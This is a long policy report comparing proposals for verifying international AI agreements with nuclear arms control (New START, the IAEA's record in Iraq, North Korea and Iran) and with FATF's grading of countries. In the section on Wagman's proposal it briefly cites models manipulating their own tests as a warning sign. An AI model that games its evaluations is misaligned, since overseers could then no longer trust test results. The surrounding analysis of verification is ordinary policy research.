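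It did not settle every dispute. From 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The two countries still disagreed about this when the meetings stopped.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Both governments pause inspections because of the pandemic; notifications continue |
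| February 2021 | They extend the treaty by five years, the most it allows |
| August 2022 | Russia bars inspectors from its sites, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions put its own inspectors at a disadvantage |
| November 2022 | Russia postpones a commission meeting in Cairo the day before it is due to open |
| February 2023 | Vladimir Putin suspends Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but says Russia will keep to the limits |
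| June 2023 | The United States stops sending most of its notifications in response |
| 5 February 2026 | The treaty expires with nothing to replace it |

The inspections never resumed after the pandemic. Both sides had agreed to pause them for good reasons, but the pause made it easier for Russia to refuse them later, because it did not have to expel any inspectors. The commission could not help, since a government can avoid a complaint by not attending the meetings.

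It is hard to say how much the treaty changed. When it took effect, Russia had only 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers, below those limits. America had 1,800 deployed warheads and 882 deployed missiles and bombers, so it had to make cuts. The treaty may also have stopped Russia from building up later. American officials judged that Russia stayed close to the warhead limit after the inspections ended, perhaps going slightly over for parts of 2024. Each side certainly learned more about the other's forces from the inspections. That knowledge can prevent an arms race based on exaggerated fears, even if it doesn't lead either side to dismantle missiles.

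### The Joint Verification Experiment

Another precedent is a dispute over measuring equipment. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify the treaty. American officials doubted that they could estimate the size of Soviet explosions using distant earthquake detectors, and some accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit. The Americans wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed and shortened the cable. The Soviets preferred seismic readings.

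In 1988 they tried both methods on both countries' bombs. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each side gained experience with the other's equipment and test site, and the Americans got a direct measurement to check their seismic estimates against. In June 1990 the governments signed new rules that let each measure the other's larger tests on site. The treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

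The two governments had said since 1976 that they would observe the limit, so the main gain was access rather than smaller explosions. Relations were also improving quickly, and the experiment might have led nowhere five years earlier. But the experiment settled a technical dispute that had given the treaty's opponents a respectable reason to keep opposing it.

### What inspectors could check in AI

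No two governments have tried anything similar with AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study published on 24 November by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, comes closest on paper. It starts from the need to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. For example, "Our models are safe" is too vague to check, but "This data centre trained nothing above 10^24 FLOP last month" is specific enough. The researchers divide the methods of checking into those based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

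Large data centres are the easiest to check because they use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents satellite pictures as an independent check on what companies publish about these sites. For individual chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to confirm where exported chips are, who is using them and whether the use is allowed, all of which could be ready in about a year.

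Finding out what the chips in a known data centre are doing takes more work. One proposal uses network taps, devices that copy the traffic between chips without interrupting it. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that they would cost 0.2–1.5% of the price of a data centre. The paper says that the basic technology is already on sale, but that questions remain about security and about fitting it into real systems.

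The copied traffic contains business secrets and customers' data, so the owner would not want to hand it over. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* suggests that the owner keep the records and give the inspectors only a signed hash of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the record. The inspectors would later pick some records at random, and the owner would feed these into a sealed computer. The computer would check them against the hashes and output only what both sides had agreed to disclose, such as whether the work was training. If 1% of the records came from forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

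This would reveal nothing about chips that the inspectors do not know exist, and it is not yet a finished system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six approaches that could back each other up, but many of the technologies involved do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attempt to defeat them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), which proposes equipment that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres, is a working paper meant partly to identify disagreements among researchers in the field. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful, concluding even under pessimistic assumptions that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

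Small hidden sites are the weakest point. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a finding that investigators could detect a secret facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, but acknowledges that this figure comes from a single study. The study does not show that smaller sites would escape detection, but the Scher agreement forbids unmonitored clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which is far below the smallest size anyone has shown they could find. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the agreement's upper compute threshold in about three days.

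In a fairly modest joint experiment on AI, each country could run a harmless training job in one of its own data centres while the other's engineers tried to work out the job's size. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use the official dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would prefer to limit the dialogue to exchanging good technical practice, without anything that looks like arms control. A small experiment might suit both proposals, since it would not commit either government to a limit on AI.

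### Missiles and training runs

AI is in some ways easier to monitor than arms, because the chips come from a few factories and large numbers of them need a great deal of power and cooling.

A missile is a weapon whatever its owner intends, but the same chips can serve customers and train a banned model on the same day, so an inspector who counts them learns only what their owner could do. Missiles also stay in place long enough for another party to raise a complaint. The arms control commissions could meet just twice a year because silos and submarines take years to build. A training run can finish in days, and it produces a file that its owner can copy and hide. An AI commission would need staff who could act within hours, and probably a right to stop suspicious work while the two sides argued about it.

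The limits on AI would also go out of date. A fixed limit on training would allow more capable models every year, whereas New START counted a warhead the same way in 2023 as in 2011. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds after signing, and Plan A builds the changes into the deal. In either case the commission would keep reopening the most contentious question in the agreement, which is where to set the limits. New START's commission had no power to change that treaty's limits.

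Secrecy is a problem for both kinds of commission, but the older treaties are encouraging. New START's inspectors counted warheads without seeing them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* applies the same principle, recommending that the parties define a narrow set of claims to check and exclude model weights, training data and customer data from the checks.

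### If relations deteriorate

Sceptics argue that commissions like these work only while relations are good, when they are least needed. The record partly supports them, but the Standing Consultative Commission went on meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and New START inspections continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea. However, the Commission could not resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar until relations improved, and the inspections did not survive the war in Ukraine, in which the United States was arming Russia's enemy. A crisis over Taiwan could end an AI commission in the same way.

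Plan A's designers largely accept this. Astral Codex Ten cites New START's expiry as a reason to achieve the deal's aims quickly, within a decade or two. One of the designers estimates a roughly 50% chance that the deal would break down or degrade badly within ten years. The designers propose destroying new data centres so that, if it did, neither side would have a huge stock of chips to race with.

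Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks this could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side could still strike back after an attack. Deliberately vulnerable data centres would tempt their owners to use them, or their rivals to seize or destroy them, before it was too late. *Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, while the alarm over a dangerous AI would come from a panel of experts who disagree. These are strong objections. A false alarm is much more likely when nobody can say exactly what a real one would look like.

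Scher and colleagues rely less on threats of that kind. They would start with confidence-building and transparency and add limits as support grew. They also want each power to use its own intelligence services, as well as the joint body, to check compliance. If the joint body stopped meeting, those services would still help, as satellites did with New START. But their main reply is that leaders who understood the danger would want a halt whatever they thought of each other, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If leaders came to believe this, they would be in a trust dilemma, and a commission that supplied good information might be enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was close to believing it in 2025.

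### Whether China would see limits as containment

Beijing may see any limit on AI as containment, since Lim and Kok report that it has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. A freeze on the number of chips would preserve America's larger stock, but a common ceiling on capability would let China catch up, because America would have to stop at the ceiling. Both designs mainly limit capability. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement, and Astral Codex Ten argues that an enforced tie would suit China better than the defeat it could otherwise expect. Similarly, the Soviets accepted limits on missile defence in 1972 partly because they feared American technology would pull ahead.

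However, the tie would last only as long as the deal. Under Plan A, each side would keep a reserve of computing power in proportion to what it had before the agreement. If the deal broke down, both sides would fall back on their reserves and China would be in second place again. China would know this whenever America threatened to leave.

China may also not think it is losing. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. Plan A's author answered that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, America would become keener. But China would become less keen at the same time. The best time for an agreement would be when neither country was confident of winning.

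People in Washington, in turn, suspect China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China takes the benefits of international agreements and uses its power to prevent others from enforcing them, so rules would mostly hold America back. The AI Futures Project put the chance that a secret programme would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win at less than 10%, and concluded that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader replied on the project's blog that slowing America down might be worth it to Beijing even if the secret programme failed. But China would have to put nearly all of its own chips under inspection to achieve this, and the project calculates that a country using only the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

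The equipment could itself cause mistrust. Avellar and Grunewald say their chip checks might one day help monitor an international agreement, but they designed them to enforce American export controls. Chinese officials would therefore first encounter these tools as part of an effort to keep advanced chips out of China. Shih and colleagues instead consider how the two countries might do research on verification that both could trust, which would let Beijing help build the equipment before anyone asked to install it in a Chinese data centre.

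## Proposals for an AI agency on the nuclear model, and the IAEA's record

The commissions that oversaw American and Soviet weapons could settle a dispute only if both sides agreed. The IAEA has its own inspectors and a board that can outvote a country under suspicion, which appeals to people who want something stronger than those commissions for AI. All four of the most prominent proposals of 2026 borrowed something from nuclear policy, even if only a comparison.

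### Four proposals in six months

In May, as Donald Trump arrived in China, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support an American-led AI body with China as a member. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* reports that he compared it to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking CAISI with other countries' AI safety institutes. This is the most practical of the four ideas, because the institutes already exist and several have tested models together. But the Network has no power over any developer, and adding China would not give it any. It was also unclear whether Trump would accept Chinese membership. By August his officials were preparing to tell dozens of countries they could not join both the American technology partnership and the Chinese AI framework, according to a Reuters report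 relayed by Financial Express.

In August, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates (2026) proposed an international organisation with elements of nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. He argued in *The choices we make about AI now are critical* that AI would be either the greatest equaliser ever invented or the worst source of injustice. Axios adds that he also wanted new national institutions. In a Reuters interview carried by The Indian Express, *Bill Gates, alarmed by AI, has policy ideas he wants to discuss*, he said that China might restrict dangerous models if the United States did so first. He had little patience for arguments about which institution to copy, comparing them to choosing a restaurant in which to discuss taxation. He cared about the criteria for taking action, which he said the United States still had to set.

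The September proposal has the most governments behind it. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists first signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries. The leaders asked companies for "mandatory" testing before release but did not say who would require it. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the call with Finland's president, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026).

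The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Five of the Network's ten members were among the first signatories, but the two with the most experience of testing unreleased models were not. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency. Trump had vowed two days earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported. None of the leading developers has its headquarters in a country that signed, so the inspections would fall mostly on others, and most signatories could signal support without giving up much.

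At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes a softer request, for governments to "begin discussions". He did not ask for an agency there, though a framework could lead to one. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation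 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to enforce the one-year deadline.

| Proposal | Powers | Budget | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | None described over states or developers | No figure reported | Not described; the existing institutes rely on developers' consent |
| Gates, August | Some form of inspection; criteria for action still to come | No figure reported | No details reported |
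| Leaders' call, September | Standards, verification and meetings; no thresholds or penalties | None | "Sufficient" for qualified evaluators; nobody named to decide what is sufficient |
| Guterres, November | Common baselines and independent oversight; no body named | No figure reported for oversight | Independent evaluation; no right of entry described |

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the September call creates no agency or binding testing regime and leaves governments to negotiate the details. That is normal for a first proposal. Eisenhower's December 1953 speech to the UN, which led to the IAEA, was also vague about inspection.

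### How the IAEA gets its power

The IAEA's authority over a country comes from an agreement the country has signed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each government then declares what material it has and where, and keeps accounts of every receipt, shipment and loss.

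Inspectors check these accounts by taking the material a plant had at the start of a period, adding what came in, subtracting what went out, and comparing the result with what they measure at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 90 kg, so if inspectors measure 89.6 kg, the "material unaccounted for" is 0.4 kg. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. So 0.4 kg is probably a measurement error.

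A large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1% error in this method would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and surprise visits, and they swab surfaces, because enrichment and reprocessing leave traces that are very hard to clean up.

If inspectors think a country has broken its agreement, the director general reports to the 35-country Board of Governors. The board can find the country in non-compliance by a simple majority. It can then cut off technical help, and it reports the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

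Those five members are also the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. They did the most to design the safeguards system, but it applies mainly to other states. The five do not have to accept full safeguards, and the agency inspects only the civilian sites they choose to offer.

### Iraq: the sites nobody had declared

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was spending billions of dollars on a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors could in theory have asked for a special inspection elsewhere, but the agency had never used this power to look for hidden sites. In practice it checked only whether a country's declaration was correct, not whether it was complete.

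Detection improved only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council made access to any site a condition of the ceasefire, and the first nuclear inspectors arrived about six weeks later. In June Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying equipment away. The trucks held parts of calutrons, large magnetic uranium-enrichment machines that most experts considered obsolete. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July.

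Enforcement was unusually strong because Iraq had just lost a war and was under almost total sanctions. Inspectors supervised the destruction of the equipment and buildings. This success is weak evidence of what the agency can do in a country that has not been defeated. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States still invaded less than two weeks later, and its own search afterwards found no such programme either.

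The agency learned from its failure before 1991. In May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state also declares its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and manufacture of parts such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit related locations at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on site, and can take environmental samples there. About 140 states now apply it. But the protocol is voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can decline to sign, although refusing will attract attention.

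### North Korea: a discrepancy and a refusal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors tested this by dating the plutonium. Reactor plutonium contains an isotope that slowly decays into americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several separations between 1989 and 1991, and the waste did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors. They could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores, and waste from them might have settled the question.

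This was excellent detection work, done within months by an agency that had just missed a huge programme in Iraq. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The board reported the case to the Security Council, which in May, with China abstaining, called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

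The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in October 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Agency inspectors monitored the freeze, which lasted about eight years. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The agency never got its special inspection of the two sites. Still, the freeze was a considerable change in behaviour, and it probably would not have happened without the discrepancy that inspectors found in 1992.

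### Iran: good monitoring and a broken bargain

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It would enrich uranium to at most 3.67% and keep at most 300 kg of it in its usual chemical form. It would also apply the Additional Protocol and let the agency monitor its centrifuge workshops and uranium mills, which ordinary safeguards do not cover. The agency reported repeatedly that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

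The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, the heaviest penalty in this case, even though inspectors had found that Iran was complying. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits one after another, and the agency reported each step. A penalty deters cheating only if it follows cheating, and no monitoring system can ensure that it does.

Iran then reduced the monitoring as well. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. About 42 kg of this uranium makes one significant quantity (25 ÷ 0.6), so Iran had enough for roughly ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

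On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left. Some returned in August to the power reactor at Bushehr. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions. On 9 September the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on a procedure for visiting the bombed sites. The sanctions returned at the end of that month, and in November Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

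When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, inspectors had still not returned to its enrichment plants, and the agency could not account for its 60% enriched uranium. Fox Business described the war as still going on in May, which makes inspections difficult. Iran's government accuses the agency of giving its attackers a pretext. Whether or not that is fair, other governments may conclude that opening their sites to inspectors brings risks without protection, and an AI agency would face the same suspicion.

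### Staff, money and years

The IAEA employs about 2,500 people, including a few hundred inspectors. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, more than a third of which goes to safeguards. It carries out around 3,000 inspections and other checks a year in more than 180 countries.

An AI agency could have a budget as large as the IAEA's. Chatham House, the London research institute, cites industry estimates that the biggest cloud and AI companies would spend $527 billion on infrastructure in 2026, about a thousand times the IAEA's regular budget. But AI testers earn much more than most inspectors, and they need computing power. Chatham House says most regulators have neither the staff nor the computers to evaluate frontier models themselves. UK AISI, probably the strongest public tester, had about 100 staff in May.

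An AI agency on the IAEA model would find time harder to secure than money. The IAEA's statute came into force in July 1957, three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech. The board approved the first safeguards rules in 1961, and inspections began soon afterwards, at first on small reactors. Inspections of a country's entire nuclear industry under the NPT began only in 1972, in Finland, and the Additional Protocol followed in 1997.

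An AI agency that kept to the same schedule from September 2026 would be established in spring 2030 and start modest inspections around 2035. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticises the September call, saying that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He says the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing laws, with prison terms for executives if necessary.

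He is right about the usual pace, but inspections can start quickly. Inspectors reached Iraq six weeks after the Security Council ordered inspections, because the agency already had trained people and the great powers agreed. Most of the delay in the 1950s was political. Lehane's plan to start from existing institutes would therefore save some time on recruitment and methods, but none on persuading the United States and China.

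### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Hatz's review found that researchers often discuss the IAEA as a model, and that most of them also stress its limits. AI resembles nuclear technology in some ways. Both have peaceful and dangerous uses that are hard to separate, and both depend on specialised equipment that few suppliers can make. An agency with its own technical staff could be more credible to third countries than either superpower's intelligence services, as the IAEA was on Iraq in 2003.

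The deepest technical difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. The IAEA's accounting works because stolen plutonium is missing from the store. A trained model is a file that someone can copy without changing the original, so the same accounting would not reveal the theft. Researchers who defend the analogy answer that an agency should count chips, which are more like plutonium in this respect. Hatz cites Baker (2023), who studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification and concluded that AI verification could become about as manageable if governments concentrated on hardware and developed the methods early. Counting chips is a good answer for the training of new models, but it does not help with models that already exist. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips, concede that the release of trained weights has no close nuclear parallel.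 They add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

There is also no agreed dangerous quantity of AI. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls every year as algorithms improve. Defenders of the nuclear model can reply that the IAEA's figures were conventions too. Its threshold for plutonium is 8 kg, although the Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg, and critics have long wanted a lower figure. A rough threshold can be useful, but the IAEA has kept its figures for decades, and an AI agency could not keep its own for that long.

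The objection that AI developers are private companies is weaker than it looks, because companies also own many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects. The agency deals with their governments, which require the companies to cooperate. But a government licenses its nuclear plants from the start and knows what is in them. Chatham House points out that most governments lack the expertise and legal power to examine private AI models or compel disclosure, so many could not give an international inspector access that they do not have themselves.

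Chatham House also argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. The IAEA's centrifuge inspections offer at least a partial answer to the point about weights. In the early 1980s, the agency and the countries with centrifuge plants agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times a year, along routes that protected the designs. AI verification proposals that leave weights out of the checks follow the same reasoning. But the centrifuge agreement took about three years of talks among countries that mostly trusted each other.

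No comparable arrangement deals with the American incentive, and the nuclear precedent is least helpful here. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China first, because the leading developers are there. The IAEA has never had to constrain its most powerful members in this way. Any limits on those members' weapons came from bilateral treaties with their own commissions.

The Baruch Plan illustrates a risk of American leadership in particular. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to preserve America's lead. They think the NPT became possible only later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. A US-led AI body that invited China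 to join would look to Beijing much like the Baruch Plan.

Many of the critics also doubt that governments fear AI enough to cooperate. Governments in 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima, whereas governments today still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Chatham House expects that durable cooperation may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing would hurt politicians more than acting. Hatz draws the lesson from the 1940s that such moments can make radical proposals briefly respectable, which is a reason to work out an agency's powers in advance. But the Baruch Plan failed even though it came at such a moment and had a far more detailed design than any of the four proposals of 2026.

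A narrower agency would fit the nuclear precedent better. The United States and China might agree to keep the most dangerous capabilities from everyone else, and to give third countries access to chips and models if they let inspectors check their data centres. Hatz describes several schemes like this, including "Chips for Peace". They have a chance because they require little of the two strongest powers. For the same reason, they would do little about the race between those powers. Countries such as Kenya and South Africa, which signed the September call partly to narrow the gap in access to AI, might also see the schemes as a way to make that gap permanent.

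## Proposals for a standards body that grades countries, and the record of finance and aviation

An AI agency modelled on nuclear inspections would need inspectors inside American and Chinese data centres, and neither government is likely to admit them soon. Other proposals would have each government regulate its own companies and an international body grade the governments. Finance and aviation have decades of experience with roughly this arrangement.

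### Certifying governments

Trager (2026), who earlier modelled how diplomatic statements can carry information even when the speaker gives up nothing to make them, proposed a standards body that would grade countries in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. He sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI. A standards body would need only a declaration by leaders or ministers, and he thinks they could set it up within months.

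Members would first agree on safety standards. The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require developers to accept outside assessments, and require that people can supervise and stop any AI that is building its own successor. Each government would then write the standards into its own law. The body would certify the countries that met them, name the ones that didn't, and ask members to trade AI technology only with certified countries. Members could turn away AI products whose supply chains ran through a badly regulated country. They could also stop selling such a country chips, cloud computing or the most capable models.

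The body would read each country's laws and executive orders, which are public, to check whether the country had adopted the standards. It would not send inspectors to companies. To assess their conduct, it would rely on data from the firms that supply computing power and on information that leading developers agreed to share.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a fuller version in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would require each country to license large training runs, the firms behind them and big data centres. They suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for models, the same level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The scheme excludes any AI that a state builds under its own authority for its military or intelligence services.

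The 2023 design also tries to prevent free riding. A government that punishes a rule-breaker usually loses trade, so each government hopes that another will do it. Trager and colleagues would make imposing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate, so punishment would happen by default. But they admit that if a few key markets left, the others would have less reason to keep the restrictions, and the agreement might become voluntary or collapse.

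### The case for copying finance

In May, Wagman (2026) argued for a similar model in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*. Shlomit Wagman used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international rules in that field. She sees banks as a closer comparison for AI than nuclear arms control, because they compete fiercely, connect across borders in real time, and cannot contain financial crime alone. She calls the nuclear comparison wrong because states developed nuclear weapons at identifiable facilities, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world.

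Her second article, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), proposes that the two rivals negotiate only when to slow AI development, not how fast it should move. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a jump in how much AI research AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause particular kinds of work. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that even the companies have no shared benchmark at present, although nine of the twelve leading ones have set thresholds for extra caution.

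The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* raises the obvious objection that Washington would be unlikely to accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. Wagman answers that the two governments do not need to trust each other if cheating is likely enough to be detected and the penalty is large enough. That is the right condition for a prisoner's dilemma, but someone has to impose the penalty. FATF found someone to do so, which is the main reason to study it.

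### How the Financial Action Task Force works

RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026) traces FATF to the cocaine boom of the 1980s, when drug money poured into ordinary banks. The G7 leaders created it without a treaty, through a short paragraph in the declaration from their Paris summit in July 1989. It started with 16 members and now has 40, including every major financial centre. About 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

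FATF's standards are 40 Recommendations to governments, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. FATF can revise them quickly. It adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks.

Experts from several governments then evaluate another country's system, visit the country and publish a report with two sets of marks. Forty marks are for technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the laws and institutions each Recommendation requires. The other eleven are for effectiveness, meaning whether the system gets results, such as convictions or the recovery of stolen money.

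A country that does badly enough goes to a review group. Twenty poor technical marks are sufficient, and so are low marks for six of the eleven results. If the problems are serious, FATF puts the country on its grey list, and the country commits itself to an action plan with deadlines. The black list is for the worst cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. By comparing the full grey list of 22 countries in Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) with the later changes, one gets a total of 18 at the end of October 2026. (In June FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and removed Namibia and Algeria, according to U.S. Treasury's *Financial Action Task Force's June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* (2026), and in October it removed four more.)

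The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that grey-listing a country does not oblige American banks to run extra checks on every customer with a link to it, and that a bank's duties come from American law. Banks react anyway because they risk large penalties. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion over failures in its controls against money laundering.

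Suppose a New York bank earns $100,000 a year from an account it holds for a small foreign bank, which needs the account to make payments in dollars. Listing the foreign bank's country adds $50,000 a year in checks and raises the New York bank's estimate of the yearly chance of a $100 million fine from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected fine rises from $10,000 to $100,000 a year, so the account loses money and the bank closes it. The numbers are invented, but they show how a list can cut a country off from dollar payments without anyone ordering it.

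Côte d'Ivoire recently went through the whole procedure. FATF grey-listed it in October 2024. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), the government tightened its supervision of banks, gave investigators better information about who owns companies, and increased investigations and prosecutions. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete and arranged a visit to verify the reforms. It took the country off the list on 30 October.

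### Laws on the books and results

FATF is unusually useful here because its two sets of marks measure the gap between what governments enact and what they achieve. FATF (2022) combined the marks of 120 jurisdictions evaluated since 2013.

| | Satisfactory marks for laws | Satisfactory marks for results |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of its regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
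| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

The share of countries with adequate laws had been 36% in 2012, so governments passed many laws in ten years. On preventing criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies, 52% of countries had adequate laws, but only 9% were getting results. FATF itself complains of a "tick box" approach. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed an assessment of their own money-laundering risks in the year before the evaluators arrived, which suggests they did it to prepare for the evaluation.

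The gap is probably a little smaller than the table suggests. FATF updated its marks for laws whenever a country improved after its evaluation, but did not update its marks for results. On the recommendation about assessing risk, for example, the share of satisfactory marks rose from about 51% to 75% after the evaluations. Some countries presumably started getting better results too, and the 21% does not include those improvements. Even so, the gap is too large for this difference in updating to explain most of it.

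More recent figures are no better. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that 84% of the results assessed in the least developed countries got the lowest mark. Wagman mentions that more than 120 countries have adopted the cryptocurrency framework she helped to shape. FATF extended its rules to cryptocurrencies in 2019, yet in October 2026 its members still saw a need to "significantly accelerate" putting those rules into effect, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). According to FATF (2026), its new round of evaluations puts more weight on results, and each country now gets a roadmap with deadlines.

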